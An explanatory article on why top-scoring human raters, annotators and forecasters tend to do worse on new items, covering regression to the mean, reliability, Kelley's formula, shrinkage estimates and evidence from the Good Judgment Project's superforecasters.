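# Do the best human raters stay accurate on new items?

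## Why would the best raters do worse the second time?

Organisations that need a lot of human judgement often give a large group the same questions and keep the top scorers as judges. Test scores partly predict how people will do later, because people differ in skill. But a top score nearly always includes some luck, which does not carry over to the next batch of questions. The top scorers should therefore do worse on average the second time, even if nothing about them has changed. This is regression to the mean, in which people picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again.

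### Who gets picked, and for what

Raters include annotators who label data, graders who mark essays or check an AI system's output for harm, and forecasters who estimate probabilities for events such as next year's election. An item is a single thing that a rater judges.

Researchers usually test annotators on gold items, whose right answers are already known or agreed. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model that picks out single sounds from a recording, had outside annotators score 40 samples that experts had already scored, and kept the 128 with the lowest expected error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested 787 candidates on 20 expert-annotated samples and kept 167.

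Graders have to show that they agree with experts. More than 30 people applied to mark student essays for the *ICLE++* (2026) collection, and the researchers hired the six whose marks on sample essays best matched the expected ones. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, asked graders to confirm or reject the risk label on ten student–tutor exchanges and required eight correct answers to pass. Of 33 crowd workers who took a simplified version, 24 passed.

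Forecasters wait longer for their scores, because a question about the future can't be scored until events settle it. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the standard method, which is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project, a large research tournament, found its "superforecasters" this way. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, offers paid work supporting US policy research, mostly to people with a strong record on its own site. People in the field are familiar with the suspicion that such records are partly luck. In July 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus objected to the charge that its Pro Forecasters are "whoever ran hottest last quarter", replying that each has at least 176 resolved questions,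 with a median above 900.

The selection set is the set of items an organisation uses to score people and choose among them. A holdout set consists of items that played no part in the choice, so it gives a fresh measure of the people chosen. *SafeTutors* drew its ten test items from a pool held out of the main benchmark, but for the raters those ten are still the selection set, because raters had to pass them to be accepted.

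### How to score a rater

The simplest measure of accuracy is percent correct, so a grader who gets eight of ten gold items right has an observed score of 80%. The grader's true accuracy is the average score they would get over an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, which nobody can observe directly. On a short test, the two can differ widely. A grader with a true accuracy of 70% will get at least eight out of ten right about 38% of the time, and someone who tosses a coin for every confirm-or-reject answer will do so about one time in eighteen.

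Many items have no answer key, only a reference such as an expert's label or a panel's consensus, and then the measure is agreement. The raw share of matches flatters raters, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a human rater sorted 105 AI responses by how they handled the user's request (complying, refusing, asking for clarification and so on) and matched an automated label on 72 (68.6%). The published kappa is 0.564, which implies that chance would have produced about 28% agreement, since (0.686 − 0.279) / (1 − 0.279) = 0.564. The entrance test for *D2VBench* (2026), which poses everyday value dilemmas to language models, required a kappa of about 0.75 with the expert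 labels on 50 samples. *SIQA* (2026), on the quality of scientific images, instead used a rank correlation, which measures how closely an annotator's ordering of 30 images matches the ordering by senior annotators.

An agreement score from a few dozen items is imprecise. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the same outputs of phone-operating AI agents. The 95% interval for their agreement (kappa) was 0.685 to 0.866 on 158 representative outputs and 0.570 to 0.910 on 40 borderline ones.

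The Brier score takes account of a forecaster's confidence. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. The two-sided version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", and runs from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a 70% forecast for an event that then happens, which scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.98, much worse than the 0.5 that anyone can get by answering 50%. Even when 70% is exactly the right probability, the forecaster will get that 0.98 three times in ten, so Brier scores also depend partly on luck.

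### Two hundred people guess coin flips

Suppose 200 people each guess 20 coin flips, and an organisation keeps the 20 people with the best scores. Nobody has any skill at this, so everyone's true accuracy is 50%, but their scores will still vary by chance. About a dozen people will get 14 or more right, and the highest score will typically be 16. The chosen 20 will average just under 14 right answers, or about 69%.

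The best guessers then guess 20 new flips. Their high scores in the first round were luck, so their average falls back to 50%, give or take a few points, even though their ability hasn't changed. The average of the 20 worst guessers rises from about 31% to about 50% for the same reason, which looks like improvement.

Luck doesn't cancel out over 20 people if they were picked for their high scores. Shanks (2016) explains why in *Regressive research*. An observed score is a true score plus an error, and across a whole group the errors roughly cancel. They don't cancel in the picked group because an error that raises someone's score also makes that person more likely to be picked. Shanks simulated 200 participants, for whom the true scores were known, and found that the errors tended to be above zero in the top quarter and below zero in the bottom quarter.

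The more candidates are tested, the more luck inflates the top score. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how the oil company Atlantic Richfield usually found less oil than it expected on sites it won at auction. The highest of many estimates is likely to be too high, and more bidders make this more likely. The top score among 787 candidates is likely to overstate that rater's accuracy for much the same reason.

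### When skill counts too

Real raters do differ in accuracy. If half of the 200 instead have a true accuracy of 60% and half have 80%, and all of them judge 20 items, the 20 with the highest scores will average about 92%. Nearly all of them will come from the stronger half, so the test will have picked out stronger raters about as well as any test could. On new items they will average about 80%, their true accuracy. Luck accounted for about 12 points of their original 22-point lead over the pool's average of 70%, and skill for the other 10.

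When a score mixes luck with skill, the best raters' scores should fall only part of the way back to the average, and a short formula gives the expected size of the fall. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton reported that the grown children of unusually tall or short parents were, on average, only two-thirds as far from average height as their parents. Unusually tall children also have parents who are closer to the average than they are, which is a good sign that the cause is statistical.

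### Other things that lower a second score

Regression to the mean can happen without any rater changing, whereas drift is a real change in a rater's accuracy or strictness over time. The cleanest way to see drift is to compare scores given to the same items at different times. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* does this with clinical exams, using filmed performances that examiners scored at different points in the sequence. The same performance scored 6.2% lower when it came late than when it came early, and because the films were identical, the change was in the examiners.

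Drift in a single person can be much larger. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows annotators through 200 images each, in the order they saw them. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. A test on the first 100 would have given that annotator an excellent score that owed hardly anything to luck, but it would not have predicted the decline.

Raters whose skill hasn't changed can do worse the second time because the new items are harder. This is a constant worry in forecasting, where the questions change every season. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects to comparing AI systems with human forecasters on different question sets, and the same objection applies to comparing one forecaster across two years. The usual remedy is to score people against others who answered the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein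 describe a version that subtracts the average forecaster's score on each question from the person's own score and divides by the spread. An exam question can also change in difficulty between sittings because of what schools teach or because it has leaked, which *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* calls item drift.

The best raters may also do worse because they put in less effort the second time. People try hard on an entrance test, so a pass shows what they can do when the result matters to them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) compared several ways of checking workers on an object-detection task. Quality declined as workers did more tasks if there were no visible gold items, or if the gold items all came at the start, much like an entrance test. Quality held steady when gold items appeared at regular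 intervals, but many workers in the checked groups quit after a few tasks, so this result may partly reflect who stayed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches and found that runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, very long runs became more common in the same late batches where agreement fell most steeply.

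*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that only a small portion of long-term crowd workers did the bare minimum. Employers can also discourage slacking through pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a scheme that estimates each annotator's quality from gold items and pays accordingly. The scheme only works while the gold items stay hidden, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can work together to identify them and give them extra attention.

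Lower effort and drift overlap. The annotator whose performance collapsed after 120 images also failed four of ten attention checks, and had probably stopped trying. The distinction still matters because checks and pay can restore effort but do little for an examiner whose standards have gradually risen. Remedies for effort or drift don't affect regression to the mean. It appears in full on the first new items, and it raises low scores and lowers high ones, whereas harder items lower both.

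### What a second score can show

A fall in the chosen raters' accuracy doesn't show whether the selection worked. In a pool of 200 raters who all have a true accuracy of 80%, the 20 top scorers would average about 94% on the first 20 items and 80% on new ones. This is close to the fall from 92% to 80% in the mixed pool above. But selection raised accuracy from 70% to 80% in the mixed pool and achieved nothing in the uniform one. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the raters who were not chosen do on the same new items.

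Medical researchers have run into this for decades. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The population as a whole did not change, but the 285 people with high readings the first time averaged more than 2 mmHg lower the second time. A clinic that called back only those 285 would have seen an improvement and missed everyone whose reading went from normal to high. *Regression to the mean* (2005) adds that the effect grows more noticeable as measurement error increases. An organisation that never retests its rejected candidates likewise misses any who would pass the second time, and using a short test increases the measurement error.

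A good second score doesn't prove that the selection worked, either. In the uniform pool, the chosen 20 get 80% on new items, which may be all the employer wanted, but any 20 people from that pool would have done the same. Training can also raise the score. The six graders hired for *ICLE++* reviewed their mistakes on the sample essays in a further session before they started, so their later marks reflect both that session and the selection. Employers also often keep selecting after the first choice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excludes from its final analysis any annotator whose correlation with the others drops below 0.60, so the remaining annotators have passed two selections, and their average can stay high even if many of the original 167 got worse.

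## How far should a top score be expected to fall?

How far the best raters' scores fall on new items depends on how much of the spread in the original scores came from skill. An organisation can estimate that share from the original test and predict the fall before raters judge any new items.

### Splitting a score into accuracy and noise

The standard model has two parts:

observed score = true accuracy + noise

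Noise is the luck in a score, such as a correct guess or an item on a subject the rater happens to know. The model assumes that noise averages zero and is unrelated to true accuracy. *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability* (Lewis, 2018) derives most of the results below from assumptions like these.

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Because the two parts of the score are unrelated, their variances add up:

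variance of observed scores = variance of true accuracy + variance of noise

Reliability is the first of these parts as a share of the total:

reliability = variance of true accuracy / variance of observed scores

The coin-flip guessers all had the same true accuracy, so their test had a reliability of 0. A test with no noise would have a reliability of 1. Lewis shows that reliability also equals the correlation between two equivalent tests of the same people. An organisation can therefore estimate it by splitting its gold items in half and correlating raters' scores on the two halves.

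### Kelley's formula

The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another passes through both averages. Its slope is the covariance of the two quantities (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the one used to predict. Here the covariance of true accuracy and observed score is just the variance of true accuracy, because the noise is unrelated to it. The slope is therefore the reliability, which gives

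expected true accuracy = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Truman Kelley described this equation in 1927 for use in educational testing. *Kelley's Paradox* (Wainer, 2000) explains that it moves each score towards the mean of the person's group, by an amount that depends on the reliability. New noise averages zero, so the equation also predicts the average score on new items. With a reliability of 0.6, raters lose an average of 40% of their lead over the group.

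The same rule works between any two correlated measures, with the correlation as the slope. In the simulation by Shanks, two measures correlated at 0.28, and the bottom quarter on one averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean. The rule predicts that that group will average about 0.37 standard deviations below the mean on the other measure, and it averaged 0.34 below.

### Two hundred annotators and 50 gold items

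Suppose 200 annotators have a mean true accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each judges 50 gold items. The variance of true accuracy is 5² = 25 squared points. The noise variance for a rater with true accuracy p is p(1 − p)/50, which averages 31.5 squared points across the pool. Observed scores therefore have a variance of 56.5 squared points and a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The reliability is 25/56.5, or 0.44.

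If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean:

80 + 1.75 × 7.5 ≈ 93%

Kelley's formula then predicts their average on new items:

80 + 0.44 × (93 − 80) ≈ 86%

On new items, the 20 chosen annotators lose 7 points of their 13-point lead. They are still 6 points more accurate than 20 people picked at random, so the test was worth running. But an employer who took the test scores at face value would expect errors on 7% of items and see them on 14%.

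The formula predicts an average, and individuals will vary around it. An annotator who got 47 of the 50 right (94%) has an expected true accuracy of 86%, but anything from about 79% to 92% would be unsurprising.

### When the formula goes wrong

Lewis assumes that true accuracy and noise both follow bell curves and that the noise is equally large for everyone, but concedes that this is never exactly true of real data. Kelley's formula requires only that the average true accuracy of people with a given score rise in a straight line with the score, and modest departures from this do little harm. The relationship cannot be a straight line in the earlier mixed pool, where every rater had a true accuracy of either 60% or 80%. The 20-item test had a reliability of 0.5, so the formula predicts that top scorers who averaged 92% will average 81% on new items. Nobody in the pool has a true accuracy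 above 80%, so the prediction is too high, but by only a point.

A bigger risk is borrowing a reliability figure from a different population. Lewis warns that reliability is specific to the population in which it was measured. If earlier screening had already narrowed the spread of the annotators' true accuracy to a standard deviation of 3 points, the same 50 items would have a reliability of only 0.22. A test vendor's published figure may come from a much more varied group than the people who apply for a particular job.

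The estimate also depends on which group's average the score is moved towards. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that a person has as many different estimates as there are groups they belong to. Suppose the annotator with 94% is a trained linguist, and linguists in the pool average 86%. With the same reliability, moving the score towards their average instead of 80% raises the estimate from 86% to 89.5%.

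Brennan also objects that the estimates are biased. An annotator whose true accuracy is 90% would get an average estimate of about 84% over many tests. This is true, and it is a good reason not to print shrunken scores on certificates. But an employer sees the score and has to guess the accuracy. Among people with the same observed score, the estimates are right on average, unlike the raw scores.

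### Near the ceiling

The noise in a score shrinks as a rater's true accuracy approaches 100%. On 50 items, its standard deviation is 5.7 points for a rater with a true accuracy of 80%, but 3.1 points for one with 95%. The bell curve also fits good raters less well, because it allows scores above 100%. For a test of only 10 items, it would put the average of the top tenth at about 104%.

The beta-binomial model avoids this. It treats each answer as right or wrong and gives true accuracy a beta distribution, which is confined between 0 and 100%. In this model, the top tenth of the 200 annotators average about 92% on the test and 85% on new items, each a point lower than the bell curve suggests. Kelley's formula still holds, because the line relating test score to expected true accuracy is exactly straight in this model. The formula predicts a true accuracy of only 89% for an annotator who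 scores 50 out of 50.

Easy tests can also produce many ties for first place. A rater with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 items right about 36% of the time, and one with 95% does so about 8% of the time. If most of the pool is this good, many people will get perfect scores, and the employer will have to choose among them on some other basis.

### How reliability grows with test length

Making the test longer raises its reliability, because skill accumulates faster than luck. Take k equivalent tests and add up the scores. Each person's true part is k times as large, so its variance is k² times as large. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance is only k times as large. Dividing the true variance by the total gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where R is the reliability of one test:

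reliability of a test k times as long = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Increasing the number of gold items from 50 to 200 (k = 4) raises the reliability from 0.44 to 0.76. The formula is also needed after correlating two halves of a test, because that correlation is the reliability of only one half. In the example, two halves of 25 items each would correlate at about 0.28, and applying the formula with k = 2 gives 0.44 for the full 50 items.

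With the bell-curve approximation, the 200 annotators would do as follows:

| Gold items | Reliability | Top tenth's score on the test | Expected on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 96% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 93% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 91% | 87% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 90% | 88% |
| 500 | 0.89 | 89% | 88% |

A perfect test would pick 20 people with an average true accuracy of just under 89%. The gap narrows mostly because the left-hand score falls, and only a little because the test picks more accurate raters. An employer who mainly wants to know how accurate the chosen raters will be can estimate this more cheaply by correcting the scores from the 50-item test.

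The Spearman–Brown formula requires the added items to be equivalent to the old ones. If a team writes 50 careful gold items and then pads the test with 150 ambiguous ones, the real gain will be smaller than the formula gives. Giving all the raters the same items helps a little, though. Some of the luck in a score comes from drawing an easy or hard set, and when everyone shares a set, this luck raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't affect their ranking.

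### Why the very best scorer is overrated most

Kelley's formula gives the expected fall as (1 − reliability) times the person's lead over the group average. Everyone above the average loses the same share of their lead, so the person with the largest lead loses the most points. In the beta-binomial version of the example, the top scorer among the 200 typically gets about 97% and has an expected true accuracy of 87%. The top scorer's expected fall is about 9 points, compared with less than 7 for the top tenth as a whole.

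Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. If three options have equal value and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks when the true values differ, though more slowly than they first reported, because their simulation had a mistake. The *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average shortfall of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. In the second case, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, so the top estimate can be too high even when it belongs to the best option.

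Testing more people widens the gap between the top score and the top scorer's true accuracy. With 50 gold items each, the best of 20 annotators would typically score 92% and have an expected true accuracy of 85%. For the best of 2,000, the figures are 99% and 88%. The top scorer from the larger pool would be expected to be about 3 points more accurate, but would typically score about 7 points higher.

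Testing fewer people on more items can find equally accurate annotators with fewer judgements. An organisation that needs 20 annotators could give 50 gold items to 2,000 people, which takes 100,000 judgements, or 200 gold items to 200 people, which takes 40,000. In this example, the 20 top scorers would have a true accuracy of about 87% either way, but their average test score would be 96% if they came from the larger pool and 89% if they came from the smaller one.

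### Correcting the scores

Shrinkage applies Kelley's formula to every rater, using a reliability estimated from the same test. The steps are:

1. Average the scores of the whole pool, including the people who will not be chosen. In the example this gives 80%.
2. Calculate the variance of the observed scores (56.5 squared points).
3. Estimate each rater's noise variance as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items, and average the results (31.5).
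4. Subtract the noise from the total to get the variance of true accuracy (25), and divide by the total to get the reliability (0.44).
5. Move each score towards the group average, keeping 44% of its distance.

The subtraction in step 4 comes out negative if the scores vary less than would be expected from luck alone. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) sets the variance of ability to zero in that case. Every rater's estimate is then the group average, because the scores show no sign that the raters differ in ability.

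Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. A Bayesian estimate combines a person's own results with a prior expectation, and here the prior comes from the rest of the pool. In this example, shrinking a score with the beta-binomial model is the same as pretending that the annotator had already judged 63 other items and got 80% of them right. Someone who got 47 out of 50 right then has an estimated accuracy of (50.4 + 47) / 113, or 86%.

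The reliability estimate has its own error, which is large when there are few annotators. With 200 annotators, the estimate is usually within about 0.06 of the true value of 0.44. With 20, estimates from 0.18 to 0.58 would be unsurprising, so a small team may do better to combine several rounds of testing before relying on the estimate.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if everyone has completed the same number of items and belongs to one group. It can change which person to choose when some have completed more items than others. In the example, an annotator who scored 92% on 50 items has an expected true accuracy of 85%, while one who scored 90% on 200 items has 88%, so the second is the better choice.

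Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, found a more dramatic reversal in toxoplasmosis infection rates across 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above the expected rate, but it had very little data, and its estimate shrank to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest figure had much better data, so its estimate fell only from 21% to 19%, which put it first.

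### Eighteen baseball players

The classic demonstration of shrinkage, in the same paper by Efron and Morris, uses baseball batting averages. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts ("at-bats") that produce a hit, so it works like percent correct on a hard test. Efron and Morris tried to predict the rest-of-season averages of 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season.

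The formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average, after a transformation that made the noise about equally large for everyone. The top four players had averaged 0.367 in their first 45 attempts. Shrinkage predicted 0.284 for the rest of the season, and they averaged 0.286. The bottom three rose from 0.178 to 0.267. Over all 18 players, the shrunken estimates had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the raw averages, and were closer to the truth for 15 of them.

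Shrinking can be expected to help with other players too. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) describes a theorem by James and Stein showing that shrinking gives a smaller expected total error than using the raw scores, whatever the true abilities are. The theorem holds when there are at least four people and the noise is normal and equally large for all of them.

Brown repeated the test on 567 players from the 2005 season, using the first three months to predict the last three. Predicting the overall average, 0.240, for every player was more accurate than using each player's raw average. The best shrinkage method cut the squared error by about another 40%. Much of this improvement came from the difference between pitchers, who are not hired for their batting and averaged 0.153, and everyone else, who averaged 0.255. Within each group, the better shrinkage methods did about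 as well as the group's average. This suggests that a known difference in annotators' backgrounds can be as informative as a short test.

The theorem applies to the total error, so the estimate for an individual can still be poor. Roberto Clemente, the top batter in the 1970 sample, averaged 0.400 over his first 45 attempts. His shrinkage estimate was 0.290, and he finished with 0.346. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose as a hard case, because his earlier seasons had shown how good he was.

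Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the excessive shrinkage to the bell curve assumed for true ability, which makes players like Clemente almost impossible. A curve with heavier tails allows for a few exceptional people and shrinks extreme scores by a smaller proportion. On the baseball data, it also reduced prediction error by up to 7%. The small sample may also contribute. *Learning from a lot* (2017) attributes much of the excessive shrinkage to the difficulty of estimating the spread of ability from 18 players. Adding 10,000 simulated players improved that estimate, but extreme scores shrank only slightly less.

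Efron and Morris also tried capping how far any score could move. With one such cap, Clemente's estimate rose to 0.334, much nearer the truth. But the second- and third-placed batters, Frank Robinson and Frank Howard, had mostly been lucky, and the cap made their estimates worse. An employer looking at three outstanding scores on a single test needs outside evidence, such as a record on earlier projects, to tell which one mostly reflects skill rather than luck.

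Estimates for individuals are so uncertain that it helps to report a range with each one. A range that treats the estimated average and spread as exact will usually be too narrow. *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) develops intervals that contain the true value about as often as stated, and demonstrates them on the same 18 players.

### How many gold items are enough?

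Gold items use up time that raters could spend on items whose answers nobody knows yet. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks where people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest case, each worker's guesses run too high or too low by a constant amount, and the gold items serve to measure that bias and remove it. If each worker answers 100 items, of which k are gold, the error in the final answers is proportional to

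(1 + 1/k) / (100 − k)

The error is smallest with 9 gold items (k = 9) and would be about 65% larger with either 1 or 50. In general, the best number of gold items is close to the square root of the number of items each worker answers. That number rises to about 15 in 100 if workers also differ in how erratic they are.

Far fewer gold items are enough if a statistical model estimates the workers' biases and the unknown answers together, because it also uses each worker's agreement with the others. The best number of gold items per worker falls to the worker's total number of answers divided by the square root of the number of unknown items. If each worker gives 100 answers and there are 10,000 unknown items, that is one gold item each. But this depends on having the right model. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and analysed their answers with a model that ignored bias, the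 best share of gold items rose to almost half.

They also tested the simple rules on real data. For 386 people predicting the results of American football games, the theory closely matched the best number of gold items. For 155 students guessing the prices of household goods, it gave too low a number, though using that number would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

The square-root rule is a poor guide to picking the best raters, because Liu and colleagues use it to get accurate combined answers while keeping all their workers. A test of nine gold items would have a reliability of about 0.13 for the 200 annotators. Around 30 of them would get all nine right, with an expected true accuracy of 82.5%, and their tied scores would give no basis for choosing which 20 to keep.

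In *Cheaper and Better*, Li and Liu (2015) simulated 31 workers labelling 1,000 yes-or-no items, and selected workers by their scores on between 3 and 45 gold items. The final labels became more accurate as the number of gold items grew. Penalising workers whose scores were uncertain worked better than using raw scores, but the advantage shrank with more gold items.

Ten gold items, their usual number, worked well for Li and Liu because their simulated workers were so different from one another. True accuracy had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and many workers were no better than chance. In a pool like that, ten items have a reliability of about 0.70. Among the 200 annotators, whose standard deviation is 5 points, it would take 147 items to reach the same figure. The general rule is

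items needed = (noise variance of one item / variance of true accuracy) × R / (1 − R)

where R is the reliability wanted. For the annotators the first ratio is 63, so a reliability of 0.5 takes 63 items, 0.8 takes about 250 and 0.9 takes nearly 570. A short test is good at removing people who are guessing, and much weaker at ranking the competent ones who remain.

Long tests need many gold items, which are hard to collect for tasks where right answers are scarce. Reusing a small set is risky because workers notice and flag the repeats, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out.

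## Do top forecasters stay on top in the next season?

The Good Judgment Project is the best-known organisation to pick top raters on one set of questions and score them on another. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of events in politics, economics and public health. The forecasters it chose stayed well above average in later seasons. It is hard to tell how much of this was skill they already had, because the project changed their working conditions as soon as it chose them.

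### How the project chose its top 2%

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting project that ran for four seasons of about nine months, each with 85 to 147 resolved questions. The project assigned most people to a condition at random. In "prediction polls", they stated probabilities, either alone or in teams whose members could talk to each other. In prediction markets, they used play money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened. At the end of a season, the project ranked people within each condition, by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the markets, and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters in the next season.

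The 2% cut-off had no special significance. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the project gave a name to the top 60 of 2,800 people without any evidence of a natural gap between them and the people just below. Atanasov and colleagues say that the cut-off suited the size of the tournament, and that widening it to 5% would probably do little harm. According to Hatch, the company that grew out of the project still requires people to forecast at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open before it will consider certifying them as superforecasters.

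### Did superforecasters defy regression to the mean?

Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, defying the expected regression to the mean two years in a row.

Luck must have contributed to the scores that got the superforecasters chosen. If the group's lead didn't shrink, something must have raised its members' true accuracy enough to make up for the lost luck. It might have been motivation or the "enriched environments" that Mellers and colleagues list, alongside ability and skill, among the causes of the superforecasters' success. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

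A more modest claim is that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites page 104 of *Superforecasting*, the popular book by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and Dan Gardner. It cites the same page for a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. Slate Star Codex's review of the book repeats both figures, so the two accounts are not independent evidence.

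If places in the top 2% went by chance, only 2% of the people who held one would get one again the following year. Kokotajlo (2019), in a post for AI Impacts, takes the 70% as proof that the superforecasters' success wasn't mostly luck, while allowing for "some regression to the mean". The 70% does rule out pure luck, but it is also much higher than the correlation of 0.65 would suggest. If scores in both years follow bell curves and correlate at 0.65, about 27% of the top 2% will finish there again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

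The 70% who kept their "status" were probably superforecasters who finished in the top 2% again, not just those who remained members. Membership seems to have lasted better than that, since 107 of the 126 superforecasters in Season 3 (85%) carried on in Season 4. Atanasov and colleagues explain that superforecasters kept their place unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters. Comparing a membership figure with chance would therefore be meaningless, because a group of lucky guessers could have kept their places too. If the 70% does count repeat top 2% finishes, the likeliest reason it is so high is that working in elite teams improved the superforecasters' scores.

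### How well one set of scores predicts another

Correlations among ordinary forecasters avoid this problem because the project had not promoted those forecasters. The table also includes the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament on combining human forecasts with machine models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed it in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*.

| Forecasters | Scores compared | Correlation |
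|---|---|---|
| 515 in Good Judgment Project polls | Random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| 412 in Good Judgment Project polls | Ranks in Seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| 244 in Good Judgment Project polls | Ranks in Seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| 237 in Good Judgment Project markets | Ranks in Seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
| 508 in Good Judgment Project markets | Ranks in Seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |
| 326 volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Two sets of questions in one season | 0.36 |
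| 547 paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Two sets of questions in one season | 0.54 |

The season-to-season ranks come from Atanasov and colleagues. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected the other figures from earlier studies. They also repeated the random-halves analysis and got 0.74.

All of these correlations are clearly above zero, so forecasting skill persists. But with a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, the top forecasters should still fall a long way toward the mean. On a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. By the same rule as in Kelley's formula, they should average about one standard deviation above it in the next season, roughly the cutoff for the best sixth of forecasters. About 12% of them would make the top 2% again. For market traders, with a correlation of about 0.2, the top 2% should average only half a standard deviation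 above the mean in the next season.

These predictions assume that the pattern among ordinary forecasters also holds at the very top, which nobody has checked. Atanasov and colleagues left out people who quit or switched between polls and markets. They also had to leave out everyone who became a superforecaster, because those people moved to different conditions. Removing that 2% barely changes a rank correlation, but they are the people an employer would most like to know about.

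### Why the correlations differ so much

A shortage of questions can't be the main reason the season-to-season correlations are low. More questions make scores more reliable, so a season of over 100 questions might be expected to predict the next season better than a random half of only 21 or 22 questions predicts the other half. If the Spearman–Brown formula applied, a correlation of 0.75 on a test as short as those halves would rise to about 0.89 with 60 questions. The actual season-to-season correlations were about half that.

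A more likely reason is the passage of time. Random halves of a person's questions come from the same seasons, so anyone who had plenty of time for forecasting in those months will have done better on both halves. A year later, the same person may have a new job or have lost interest. The halves therefore agree partly because people put similar effort into both. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that how often people updated their forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 across halves. Accuracy was also more consistent for people's last forecast on each question (0.83) than for their first (0.68), perhaps because last forecasts depend more on updating.

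Whether following the news every day counts as skill depends on what the employer wants, but a forecaster who does it is useful for as long as the habit lasts. Kokotajlo argues that the year-to-year correlation understates how predictable accuracy could be, because the forecasters were volunteers who sometimes had other demands on their time, and full-time staff would be more consistent. This is plausible, but it is a guess because the project didn't study full-time staff.

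The scoring differed too. The random halves used scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and covered people who had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions. The season ranks came from leaderboards that filled in a typical score for skipped questions. A talented forecaster who skipped most questions would finish near the middle, and could rise in the next year's ranking just by answering more of them. Market earnings are even more erratic, because one large bet can determine a trader's result for the season, whereas the Brier score on a single poll question can't be worse than 2. The gap between polls and markets could be due to chance in the first pair of seasons (p = 0.10), but that is unlikely in the second (p < 0.001).

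Both correlations from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition come from splitting the questions within a season, so they should be close to the 0.75. The lower one, 0.36, is for volunteers recruited on the web, including some who made as few as five forecasts, and scores based on so few forecasts are mostly noise. The 0.54 is for workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A paid crowd may well include more people who click through without thinking, which would widen the spread of true accuracy and raise the correlation even if the test is no better.

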